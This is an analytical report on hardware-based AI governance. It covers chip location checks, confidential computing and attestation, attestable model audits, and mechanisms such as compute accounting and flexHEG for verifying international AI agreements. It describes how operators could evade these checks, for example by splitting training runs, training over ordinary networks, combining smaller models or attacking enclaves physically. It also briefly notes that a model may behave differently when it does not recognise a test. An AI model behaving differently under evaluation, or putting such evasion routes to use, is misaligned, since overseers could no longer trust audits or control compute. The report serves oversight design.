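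Usage data would reveal more than location alone. A large training run keeps thousands of GPUs busy together for weeks, while a public chatbot's load rises and falls with its users' waking hours. If Nvidia collects the measurements it described in 2025 from every neocloud, its staff could often guess whether a customer was training a model or running a chatbot. Like a cloud company's usage records, the measurements would not reveal a model's purpose. But a government that thought it was disclosing only where its chips were would also be giving Nvidia, its chip supplier, information about how it used them.

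Revealing where the chips are is a small loss for most civilian projects, because governments usually announce their AI data centres, often with the number of GPUs. Defence ministries and intelligence services have more to lose, and the available methods suit them poorly. A secret cluster normally has no outside connection, so it cannot answer a ping. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund proposes on-site audits for such places. These would keep the machines offline but let auditors into the building that the government most wants to keep private. The alternative, a certificate from an American company that controls the machines, would be even harder to accept.

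The checks cannot stop a model, because a chip that fails one keeps working, and the Act's wording discourages Commerce from changing that. But BIS also decides whether to license the next shipment. If a national data centre's chips stopped responding to the checks because of a cable fault, a quarrel with Nvidia or a new data protection law, the March text would require the seller to report it, and the country might wait longer for its next licence. The checks can therefore be a source of pressure, though only when the country needs more chips. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* anticipated a faster form of pressure, in which regulators would one day combine location data with a way to lock or slow chips in forbidden places. It said this would require mechanisms that chips didn't yet have.

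Host countries could get easier access to chips in return for location checks. The bill's stated aims include streamlined and larger shipments to partners whose chips carry security mechanisms, and the July 2025 redraft suggested faster licensing for chips with better mechanisms. For Malaysian or Indonesian companies that now need licences, that might justify having their chips send a signed message every few hours. However, the drafts don't guarantee these benefits and would only require Commerce to recommend where export controls could become more flexible.

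Opponents of the bill warn that foreign governments will distrust tracked chips and turn to Huawei, but for now Huawei has too few chips to replace Nvidia's. Governments that dislike the terms would do better to bargain over who holds the records. They could ask for the narrower check, which shows only that a chip is not in China, or for a copy of whatever BIS receives about chips on their territory. They have some leverage because the landmark servers must be near the data centres, so many would be in their countries.

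The March text allows Commerce to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, but does not require it to. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify an AI treaty. But the other parties to a treaty would be relying on a list compiled by the United States, and that list would leave out every chip the United States had not exported, including those in its own data centres.

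## Confidential computing, remote attestation and who vouches for a machine

The Chip Security Act's location checks would show the US government roughly where a chip is. A country that rents chips from a foreign cloud company faces another risk, because whoever runs the machines can normally read their memory, including the weights of a national model. Confidential computing runs software in a protected part of a processor that is meant to be unreadable even to the machine's operator. Remote attestation lets a distant customer check that this protection is on. Together they could stop the cloud company from reading a government's model, but the government would then have to trust the chip's maker.

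### Hiding a model from the company that runs it

Encrypting the stored weights does not hide them while the model runs, because the processor has to decrypt them first. In its brief *Confidential computing* (2025), Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre expects a mathematical solution in the long run. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but current versions are too slow for general use.

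Chip makers offer a hardware substitute, in which the processor sets aside an enclave that the machine's other software cannot read. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) explains that the processor reads encrypted data from memory, decrypts it with a key that only the enclave can use, computes, and encrypts the result before writing it back. The cloud company's administrators still control the rest of the machine but don't have the key. Early enclaves held one program or part of one. Newer ones from Intel and AMD protect a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents, so customers can move existing software into them without rewriting it.

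Protecting an AI model also requires protecting the GPU it runs on. Nvidia first offered this with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The protected virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) pieces the design together from scattered sources because Nvidia has published few specifications. The GPU's firmware is closed, so customers have to take much of the protection on trust.

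### The machine, the checker and the party that relies on the check

A dishonest operator could run an ordinary machine and tell customers it was protected. A careful customer therefore asks the machine for a signed statement about itself before sending it anything secret.

The usual names for the parties come from RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards. The machine that makes the statement is the Attester, and the statement is its Evidence. A Verifier judges the Evidence and issues Attestation Results, which a Relying Party uses to decide whether to trust the machine. For example, a bank's computer might refuse to do business with a system that it does not know to be in a good state. RFC 9334 also names an Endorser, which vouches for the machine's signing key, and a Reference Value Provider, which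 publishes what a healthy machine should report.

Suppose a ministry rents an H100 from a foreign cloud company, stores its encrypted weights there and keeps the decryption key on its own server. The table shows who plays each role if the ministry uses Nvidia's checking service.

| Role in RFC 9334 | In the ministry's case | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The rented GPU, with the protected virtual machine that uses it | The cloud company owns the machine, but the GPU's signing key comes from Nvidia |
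| Endorser | The issuer of the GPU's certificate | Nvidia |
| Reference Value Provider | The service that lists correct values for each version of the software | Nvidia |
| Verifier | The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service | Nvidia |
| Relying Party | The server that holds the key to the weights | The ministry |

Nvidia is thus the root of trust, the party on which all the other assurances about the GPU finally rest.

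### One check on an H100

A developer trying to understand the H100 listed the main steps of a check in a question on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* In the ministry's case, the steps would be as follows.

1. The ministry's software generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it with a request for a report. Because the number is new each time, the operator cannot replay an old report from a healthy machine.
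2. The GPU's driver passes the request to a control processor on the GPU. That processor returns measurements, which are fingerprints of the driver and of the firmware that starts the GPU. If someone altered the software, the fingerprints would change. The GPU signs the measurements with a secret key that Nvidia built into that one chip.
3. The Verifier takes the GPU's certificate, which links the chip's key to Nvidia, and follows the chain of signatures up to Nvidia's own. It asks Nvidia whether the certificates are still valid.
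4. The Verifier uses the certificate to confirm that the signature on the report is genuine.
5. It compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values for those versions of the driver and firmware.
6. If everything matches, the Verifier issues a signed result, and the ministry's server releases the key to the weights.

Nvidia can do most of this checking itself. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work at Intel and Nvidia, explain that Nvidia's service accepts the GPU's report, fetches the reference values, checks the signatures and returns a signed token. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends this route for its security and simplicity. Customers can also run a verifier on their own machines, but the verifier normally still contacts Nvidia for the reference values and the status of the certificates.

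The GPU's report does not cover the main processor, where the protected virtual machine runs. The maker of that processor, Intel or AMD, signs a separate report about it. Intel sells a service that checks both reports, but it passes the GPU's report to Nvidia and returns Nvidia's answer. A ministry that chose Intel's service to avoid relying on Nvidia would therefore rely on both companies.

### If Nvidia stopped vouching

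The ministry gains considerable protection. An administrator at the cloud company could no longer simply copy the model, and a company that received an American court order would have only an encrypted file to hand over. But the ministry also becomes dependent on Nvidia's keys, certificates and updates. Nobody has reported that Nvidia has ever withheld any of these from a customer for political reasons, so what follows is inferred from how the system works.

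The easiest step for Nvidia would be to refuse to answer attestation requests. It lists user authentication among the parts of its service, so it could presumably close one customer's access. The licence already treats customers differently. According to Nvidia's *API Documentation*, anyone without a licence for one of its enterprise products may use the service only to develop a confidential-computing offering, not to sell one. A US sanctions order against the ministry would probably oblige Nvidia to stop serving it, much as Microsoft had to close the ICC prosecutor's mailbox.

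A refusal would take effect quickly because the proof that a certificate is valid goes out of date. In the sample reply in Nvidia's documentation, the certificate service confirms a certificate on 11 September 2024 and lists the next update as 24 hours later. A customer could store the reference values for its current driver, which don't change, but it could not get next week's confirmation in advance.

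But a model that was already running would probably keep running, because the GPU does not need Nvidia's permission to compute. The problem would come at the next restart, when the ministry's server requested a new check and got no reply. The ministry controls that server and could set it to accept an old result, so it would have to choose between an outage and running its model without current proof that the machine was protected. This makes withdrawal a much weaker lever than the renewable chip licence that the CNAS researchers proposed, under which the chip itself would stop working.

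Revocation would be harder to ignore, because Nvidia would be declaring a certificate invalid. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* shows that the result a customer receives has fields for a certificate's expiry date, its status and the reason for any revocation. Revocation has legitimate uses, such as when a key is stolen, but unless a customer trusts the reason given, it cannot easily tell whether a revocation is for its protection or was demanded by a government. Nvidia also uses its certificate system for products other than GPUs. A sample certificate on an IETF wiki page, which covers the reference values for an Nvidia network card, points to Nvidia's servers for verification.

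The lever is stronger when the Relying Party is an institution other than the ministry. If a hospital or a foreign regulator sent data to the ministry's model only after a successful check, the ministry could not order them to accept an old result. The more institutions require attestation, the more a state loses when its machines can no longer pass.

Losing updates would weaken the secrecy that confidential computing provides long before it stopped the model from running. ANSSI notes that researchers have regularly found ways around these protections over the past ten years, and it tells cloud companies to install fixes as soon as they appear. Firmware that went without fixes for a few months might keep little secret.

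The checking service could also be used for oversight. Each request gives Nvidia a signed report from an identifiable GPU, so the company can presumably see that the chip is in use, which driver it runs and when its owner checked it. The report contains no model weights or user questions. But over many checks, Nvidia could learn something similar to what its Fleet Intelligence software would show about a neocloud.

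### What the protection costs in speed

Running a model under confidential computing on a single GPU slows it only slightly. In 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich ran language models on H100s with and without the protection and found that it cut throughput by 4% to 8%. The loss shrank as requests grew longer and the GPU handled more of them at once. On ordinary Intel processors, the protection cut throughput by less than 10%.

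Most of the delay comes from encrypting data as it enters and leaves the GPU, not from the computing itself. A model that stays in the GPU's memory therefore loses little speed, while a service that keeps swapping models loses much more. In another 2025 study, researchers at IBM and the University of Murcia loaded several models in turn on one H100 and found that throughput was 45% to 70% higher with confidential computing off.

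Confidential computing slows training most, because the GPUs constantly exchange results. Researchers at the University of Southern California reported in January 2025 that each training step on four protected GPUs took eight times as long on average as without protection, and almost 42 times as long for the worst-affected model. Nvidia says that its Blackwell chips, which encrypt the links between GPUs in hardware, run nearly as fast with the protection on as off. If so, the problem mostly affects users of older chips. For a ministry renting H100s, it is practical to hide a finished model from the cloud company, but not to train a large one in secret.

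### An audit that neither side has to take on trust

Confidential computing makes it harder for a cloud company to notice a dangerous model on its machines, but it could also let a safety auditor examine a model without getting a copy. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype to try this at the University of Cambridge, described in *Attestable Audits*. The prototype is meant for cases where the developer won't give the auditor its weights, and the auditor won't give the developer its test questions because the developer could train the model to pass them.

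In this design, an enclave first creates its own pair of keys and attests to the software it has loaded. The developer and the auditor each check that statement, then encrypt their material so that only the enclave can open it. The enclave runs the test and releases only the final score. It signs a statement that ties the score to fingerprints of the model, the test code and the test data, and records it in a public log. When someone later uses the model through another enclave, that enclave first confirms that the model's fingerprint matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model. Users or regulators who check these statements can catch a developer that submits a cautious model for testing and serves a different one to the public.

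The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use ordinary processors, so the researchers had to use a small model. They compressed Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to save memory, then gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. The table compares the enclave with the same processor without protection and with a rented Nvidia GPU.

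| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, unprotected | Nvidia L40S GPU, model not compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (tokens, or pieces of words, per second) | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General-knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about a tenth, but it needed a larger rented machine, which more than doubled the cost. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for the unprotected processor, and the ratio for the enclave is about 48. Schnabl and colleagues have not built a version for GPUs that support confidential computing, but they expect its overhead to be as low as five times, which would make audits of larger models feasible.

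The drop in accuracy matters more for safety than the price does. The model tested in the enclave was compressed, and it answered noticeably fewer questions correctly than the full model. The design includes a signed proof that the compressed model came from the full one, and the researchers suggest that a developer could then serve the full model after auditing only the compressed one. This is a weak point, because the compressed model might also be less able to do harm. A regulator should insist on an audit of the version that the public uses.

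The value of a signed score also depends on the quality of the test. The system can prove that a model scored 2.4%, but not that the questions were the right ones or that the model behaves the same way when it doesn't recognise a test.

In the prototype, Amazon is both the cloud company and the maker of the protected hardware, so everyone who relies on the result has to trust it in both roles. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can believe the statement from the maker it trusts. This makes the score more credible, but the weights and the questions then sit in every one of those enclaves, and a flaw in any of them would expose both. A government that used chips from both American and other makers would therefore trade some secrecy for more assurance.

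An attested audit could be a cheap way to oversee a national model. A foreign safety institute could test the model without holding a copy, and the ministry would not see the test questions. Some proposals for AI treaties build on this idea.

AI companies are using the same tools mainly to reassure their users. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, runs on Apple's own chips. Apple publishes the software for outsiders to inspect, and the phone encrypts a request only for servers that attest to running a published version. Meta built a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp. In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits published an assessment of that system, with a review of Meta's fixes. In June 2025 Anthropic, working with the security company Pattern Labs, described a research design that would decrypt users' data only inside a protected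 environment running approved code. The design could also help guard the model's weights against theft.

These designs address the concern that the company will read users' questions, but not the concern of users in other countries that they will lose the service. If Anthropic had run Fable 5 this way in June 2026, the Commerce Department's letter would have had the same effect.

### Does it make a foreign cloud sovereign?

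ANSSI, the French agency that awards the SecNumCloud qualification, concludes in a paper that confidential computing is not enough on its own to meet the section of the SecNumCloud rules on foreign law. A cloud service under American ownership cannot qualify simply by encrypting its customers' data during processing.

ANSSI's reasoning depends on who might attack. It distinguishes four kinds of attacker, which the table applies to a national model.

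| Attacker | Example for a national model | ANSSI's view |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer on the same machine | A company renting the neighbouring virtual machine | Ordinary separation should be enough, and confidential computing is a worthwhile extra |
| An administrator of the machine | A dishonest employee of the cloud company | Confidential computing is the only hardware protection on sale, but it needs complete attestation and specially hardened software |
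| Someone with physical access | The cloud company itself, if it turns hostile | The customer should choose a provider it trusts or use its own guarded machines |
| The chip maker, or a state able to coerce it | A government ordering Nvidia or Intel to help it | The makers do not promise protection against this |

Research published in 2025 showed that someone with physical control of a server can defeat these guarantees. According to ANSSI, chip makers say their products are not designed to resist physical attacks.

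Confidential computing therefore protects better against a curious employee than against a hostile state, the attacker a foreign ministry has most reason to fear. ANSSI advises users not to rely on it if they consider the provider untrustworthy or potentially hostile. It also notes that none of the main platforms has yet gone through Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products.

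ANSSI finds that current clouds don't adequately protect customers even against a cloud administrator. Part of the software inside a customer's virtual machine, including the firmware that starts it, usually comes from the cloud company, and the customer often can't inspect it. No cloud on offer lets customers of protected virtual machines check every step from start-up to the running program. Ready-made "confidential services" managed by the cloud company are worse, because the customer cannot meaningfully attest them. Many customers also leave their decryption keys with the same company, which defeats much of the purpose of confidential computing. They can use a separate key service instead, but then a failure of either system, or of the link between them, stops everything. Encryption also can't prevent whoever runs the machine from switching it off.

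The DSK, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, reached a similar view in June 2025. It says the technology can add a lot of security if nobody attacks the hardware physically, but does not have the promised effect if the cloud operator has to give a third party access to the hardware, or hand over or exchange its keys or certificates. A court or an intelligence agency might demand any of these.

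The Swiss centre is more favourable. It says that confidential computing makes a valuable contribution to digital sovereignty and that there is no technical reason not to use it. It accepts that customers come to depend on the chip maker, which could in theory collude with the cloud company to read protected data, but it thinks this would be extremely difficult to do, let alone keep secret.

That argument is convincing if two companies would have to conspire for their own benefit, but less so if one government has legal power over both, because it could order each of them to help and forbid them to talk about it. Where the cloud company makes its own protected hardware, as Amazon does, only one company would have to cooperate. The Swiss advice to use confidential computing for critical applications is still sound if the technology serves as an extra layer of protection, and ANSSI says much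 the same. They differ mainly on how little a customer using it needs to trust the cloud company.

In April 2026, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) added confidential computing to C5, its catalogue of security criteria for cloud companies, and the change will apply to audits that start from 1 June 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert. *Is Kubernetes ready for BSI C5:2026?* (2026), a summary by the consultancy KolTEQ, says that the new criteria rank attestation from weak, where the provider manages the check, to very strong, where the customer verifies it in a fully trusted environment. A customer at the top of that scale would be independent of its cloud company but would still depend on the chip maker's keys.

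Later the same month, the BSI published separate criteria for cloud autonomy, called C3A. One criterion is that customers must be able to manage encryption keys outside the provider's service, or have an equivalent safeguard (arc42's *C3A*). The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, said Germany must secure any non-European products it wants to keep using so that "self-determined use is possible" (press release reprinted in Silicon Saxony's *BSI*, 2026). The criteria are voluntary, though German authorities could make them a condition of public contracts.

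Her agency had already faced criticism over this approach. According to heise online's *German-French Digital Summit*, parts of the European open-source community objected when she set out how less sensitive data could go into American clouds. heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework* reports that CISPE, an association of European cloud companies, then complained that C3A offers no protection against American law and cements dependence on the big technology companies. CISPE's members compete with those companies, but ANSSI's paper supports CISPE on the legal point.

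The French and German agencies agree about the underlying problem. In a joint statement in November 2025, ANSSI (2025) and the BSI called growing reliance on non-European technology a significant liability for security and resilience. In June 2026, the two governments announced a shared definition of digital sovereignty that counts semiconductors among the critical dependencies, so it covers chip makers as well as cloud companies (BMDS, *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität*, 2026, a press release from Germany's digital ministry).

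One criterion in C3A could test the dependence on Nvidia. According to heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign*, a provider must at least once a year practise disconnecting its service from its non-European operator, without losing availability or confidentiality. The BSI's vice-president, Thomas Caspers, said that such services could not run fully disconnected for years. If the rule covers links to the chip maker, a German cloud that relied on Nvidia's checking service would have to show that its customers could still verify their machines with the connection down. Because Nvidia's sample certificate reply is valid for only a day, the provider would need either a very short exercise or Nvidia's agreement to run a copy of the service in Europe.

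## Proposals to verify international AI agreements through chips

An international agreement on AI might cap the size of training runs or require safety tests before release, and each government would want to check for itself that the others were complying. Nvidia vouches for its own GPUs, and under CSET's plan a company certified by BIS would check where they are, but neither arrangement would give a rival of the United States proof that Washington was complying. Researchers have proposed inspections and chips that several governments would control together, though nobody has yet built such a chip.

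### Why computing is harder to check than uranium

Nuclear inspectors can tell from a sample how far a plant has enriched its uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while fuel for most power reactors contains 3% to 5% and weapons usually contain about 90%. Examining a GPU does not reveal what it was used for, because it performs much the same arithmetic whether it is training a language model, answering users or forecasting the weather, and the work leaves the chip unchanged.

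Electricity use gives a rough clue to whether a site is training a large AI model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of the first 200 megawatts planned for Stargate UAE. Leading models now need far more power, but so do large climate simulations, and no published study measures how often one would be mistaken for the other from power readings.

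Software that also looks at network traffic and at how busy the chips are is better at recognising AI training. In one set of tests, it did so with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Those tests assumed a cooperative operator, and nobody has systematically tried the software on one who was disguising a training run. An operator could also split a training run into smaller jobs. Training BLOOM took 5.8 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and Ansari cites a RAND calculation that this could appear as 58 separate jobs of 10²² each.

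A cap on the size of training runs also goes out of date. Developers need less computing power every year to reach a given level of ability, and they can distil a large model into a small one. Existing laws do not solve the measurement problem either. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but it relies on developers to report the figure.

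### What inspectors could do without new chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys possible checks. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that warns of extreme risks from AI. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheat would be a government with plenty of money and skill. They ask how others could find out where AI chips are, whether known chips are being used for a large training run, and whether a safety test used the real model.

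Inspectors could start locating chips now by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Ping-based checks, which time a chip's reply to a known server, could later replace some visits. The survey recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few factories make the chips and developers are getting better at training one model across many small sites.

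The survey suggests compute accounting to check what known chips are doing. The operator records every job, inspectors verify a sample of the records, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. If inspectors could account for 8 million of the 8.8 million GPU hours that 1,000 H100s can supply in a year, the rest would be less than a third of what DeepSeek-V3's final training run used. Larger sites leave less room for error, because if 1% of a year's hours were unexplained on a campus with 100,000 such chips, that would be 8.8 million GPU hours, enough for three runs of that size.

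To confirm a record, inspectors might rerun part of the job to see whether the result matches. They would have to do this in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. During training, chips constantly exchange adjustments to the model's weights, whereas a chatbot's answer is only a few kilobytes of text. A group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside could therefore serve users but not easily join a larger training run. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code.

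Ansari is more sceptical, because developers have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. One such project exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. Nobody has published an analysis of which limit would stop the largest training runs without hampering ordinary scientific computing, so it is too early to say who is right.

Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new equipment and have a long history in arms control. They can also reveal a project's purpose, which chip measurements will not show.

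The survey concludes that governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they had to start very soon, although most of its methods need years of research. Physical access can often make up for the missing technology, but foreign inspectors would have to enter data centres and might need a temporary look at the code. Better technology would mainly reduce how much a government had to reveal, and so how much sovereignty it gave up.

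One way to reveal less is to monitor a data centre's link to the outside world instead of each chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting everything that crosses that link, so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. That would suit an agreement between two countries that make rival chips.

### What Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees would add to a chip

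Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a more ambitious proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). Petrie, Aarne and colleagues argue that the ideal would be a neutral inspector who reported only whether a state was complying, but they doubt that the major powers could agree on one. Their proposed device, flexHEG, would do this job instead.

Each AI chip and its memory would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, between the chip and everything outside. The guarantee processor could see the data and instructions going in and out, encrypt what left, and sign statements about it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would make the device erase its secrets, including the key that signs those statements. A stricter version would also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it. The sensors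 would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

The guarantee processor would issue receipts for the work it monitored. If three chips contributed to a model, each chip's receipt would record how many operations it performed, and the processors would combine the receipts into a single signed statement that the total was below a certain limit. A foreign government could check the signature and learn that the model was within the limit, without learning its exact size, design or training data. An operator could also combine the receipts from all its chips to show that none had taken part in a forbidden run, which would automate compute accounting.

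The same processor could enforce rules by blocking the chip. It could cap the number of operations that go into one model, or stop training if the model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. It could also allow a powerful model to run only on other flexHEG chips with agreed safeguards. To keep the rules current, it could block the chip unless the owner regularly installed firmware updates, for example every three months.

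The device could monitor only the data that passed through it. If a model is searching software for security holes, the processor can't determine whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. A developer might partly evade a size limit by combining several smaller models into one system, though the result would probably be less capable. Some clusters would always lack the device, so Petrie and colleagues expect it to govern only the models that need the most computing. They are confident that some version is feasible, but say that early ones may have to compromise on security.

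### How ready the methods are

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Governments could use some now, including inspections, export controls, cloud companies' billing records and rough power monitoring. Others, including software-based location checks, chip registries and identity checks on cloud customers, are "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no basic research. The rest need research and development or are speculative.

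Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a multilateral treaty needs most are the least mature. The table shows the six mechanisms that Ansari places at the core of such a treaty.

| Mechanism | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Let inspectors visit data centres, chip factories and stores | Usable now |
| Supply-chain controls | Restrict chipmaking equipment and monitor factories | Partly usable now, the rest near-term |
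| Metering on the chip | Count the operations a chip performs | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Show how a developer trained a particular model | Needs research |
| FlexHEG | Sign claims about a chip's work without revealing details | Needs research |
| Off-switches in hardware | Stop a chip that lacks a current licence | Needs research |

The finding holds for four of the six. Governments could begin with the other two, which most resemble nuclear safeguards. So the main thing missing is a way to verify a treaty without letting foreigners into the building. The ratings are one engineer's reading of published work, and Ansari accepts that chip makers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead than they have disclosed.

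Governments can most easily require new features in chips while only a few companies make the advanced ones. Ansari uses an estimate from the CNAS report on governable chips that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years before enough of the new chips were in use. If work had begun in April 2026, when Ansari was writing, enough would be in use between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari expects today's concentration of chip manufacturing to last until about 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one.

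Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful. They think engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, which would avoid much of the wait for new ones. Petrie and colleagues also suggest using some AI systems to write the verification software and others to check it. That would speed up the programming, but not installing enclosures around chips or winning foreign governments' trust.

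### Who would hold the keys

Who could use such chips against a country that accepted them depends on how the parties set up the device. Petrie and colleagues describe several options.

| Set-up | What the chip does | Who could restrict the owner through it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification only | Signs statements that the owner chooses to send | Nobody |
| Binding commitment | Follows rules that the owner has accepted for a fixed period | Nobody else, but the owner cannot withdraw early |
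| Shared rules | Refuses work that breaks rules common to all parties | The states that sign changes to the rules |
| Operating licence | Refuses some or all work without a current licence | Whoever issues the licences |

If a single government issued the operating licences, they would be equivalent to the renewable chip licences that the CNAS researchers proposed, and that government could shut down a country's computing. Location rules could have a similar effect. If chips worked only after a reply from a trusted server, whoever ran the server could disable a chip by not replying. To limit this power, Petrie and colleagues suggest hiding the chip's identity from the server and letting chips accept servers from several states.

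The proposals would require signatures from certain key states or from a large majority of members to change shared rules. No government could then order another's chips to stop. But if every key state had to sign, any of them could block a routine update, and chips that need regular updates would stop working or fall back to a reduced mode. If a large majority were enough, it could write rules that suited its own members. And if only a few powers held signing keys, Switzerland or Indonesia would have no more say over the rules than it has over BIS's export rules.

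Nobody has built a prototype of shared control over training runs, and Ansari's open questions include who would sign and what would happen if a signatory did not respond. Shared control is the only one of the 20 mechanisms that Ansari rates speculative in every form, but the promise that no state could misuse the system depends on it more than on any other.

Petrie and colleagues also suggest a guaranteed minimum level of chip use, which they compare to a bill of rights. Even if a licence lapsed or the shared rules expired, chips could run in small clusters, or run models the parties had approved as safe. For a country with a national model, this might be the most valuable part of a treaty, because it could keep the country's public chatbot running whatever the other members decided. But nobody could reliably force owners to update the guarantee, so a mistake in it would be permanent.

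Control of the keys gives little protection if the manufacturer has hidden a flaw in the chip. Ansari thinks that a state with a specialised laboratory could open and alter a few chips but not thousands of them. A backdoor added during design or manufacture is the greater danger, because it would be present in every chip in a production run. To address this risk, Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the design and source code, having experts from each side question every design choice, and taking sample devices apart to compare them with the documents. An international body would oversee the factories. Nvidia offers nothing close to this for its closed firmware. The first devices would come from factories that no such body had overseen, and the designers admit that the early system "would of course not be entirely trustworthy".

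The designers have also become less ambitious about enforcement. David Dalrymple, one of the four, originally imagined chips that would enforce agreed rules without reporting to anyone and could reject any later update that added surveillance. The report calls this infeasible for now, partly because nobody can yet define a "kill switch" precisely enough for firmware to recognise and forbid one, and adds that states might see binding rules as a violation of their sovereignty. It suggests that the closest practical substitute is probably a chip that only verifies and never forces an update. For a dependent country, this would be far safer than a chip with a licence.

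### What states accepted in nuclear inspections

States without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check the declarations, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. A government knows before it signs what the rules are and that they also apply to its neighbours. The IAEA cannot switch off a reactor. If it finds a breach, it reports to the UN Security Council, where governments decide what to do.

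Ansari draws a useful technical standard from this. An IAEA seal shows that someone has opened a container, but doesn't stop them from opening it. Chips could meet the same standard more easily than they could become tamper-proof, because a government would only have to fear that inspectors would later find evidence that it had altered them.

The comparison with nuclear controls has limits. Radiation helps border guards find nuclear material, but a smuggled GPU looks like any other electronics. Thieves can also copy a stolen model file, which they can't do with a stolen bomb core. The nuclear system took decades to build, and AI capabilities are advancing much faster than that.

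The nuclear system also treated states unequally. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises accept routine inspections only at sites they choose to offer. Other members accepted much broader inspections and were promised help with civilian nuclear energy in return. A chip treaty that opened Malaysian data centres to inspectors but left American ones closed would repeat that inequality, and Malaysia could reasonably ask for something in return, such as a secure supply of chips.

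The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a better model for two rivals. It let the United States and the Soviet Union each station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. Neither government trusted the other, but each accepted the same inspections it demanded. In AI, the equivalent would be for the United States and China each to station inspectors at one of the other's data centres.

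### Whether mutual checks would make limits credible

Governments are reluctant to restrain their own AI companies without good evidence that rivals are doing the same. If an agreement had no checks, each side would have to guess whether the other was cheating, and the more cautious side would bear the greater risk. The main argument for verification is that it lets a government keep a promise without putting itself at a disadvantage.

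Petrie and colleagues support this with a simple model of two countries deciding whether to break an agreement. In the model, the agreement is stable if detection is quick enough that a cheater has at most a 75% chance of winning the race, the parties think an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and they value victory at no more than about one and a half times the existing balance of power.

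In a simplified calculation using these figures, a government values the agreement at 1, victory at 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe at 0. Cheating is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as keeping the agreement. A government that valued victory at 3 would be tempted to cheat unless inspections cut its chance of winning to about 37%. Verification can thus sustain an agreement between governments that fear a race, but it would do much less to restrain one that cared above all about winning.

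A government might want chip-based verification even while it is racing to build advanced AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a US government project to build AI that equals or surpasses humans at every mental task. It recommends that such a project develop verification methods, including mechanisms in chips, and work with other countries on common standards. This would keep an agreement possible if the project turned out to be too dangerous to continue.

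FlexHEG could reduce a country's dependence on a foreign developer. Petrie and colleagues describe a leading developer sending an encrypted model to chips that another state controls. That state could use the model privately, but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. The developer could not revoke access. An order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could then have stopped new models from reaching foreign governments, but could not have shut down those they already had. The chips would have to work without a licence or a compulsory update, though, and the developer's government would have to allow the transfer.

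The argument against depends on how verification hardware would reach other countries. Petrie and colleagues expect the first versions to grow out of confidential computing and American export controls. They suggest that export rules could require location checks and chips that stop working if a foreign government seizes them. They expect international oversight to come later, perhaps after a serious incident. In May 2025, a month after their report, the US government rescinded the export framework they had in mind, but the Chip Security Act would revive part of that route.

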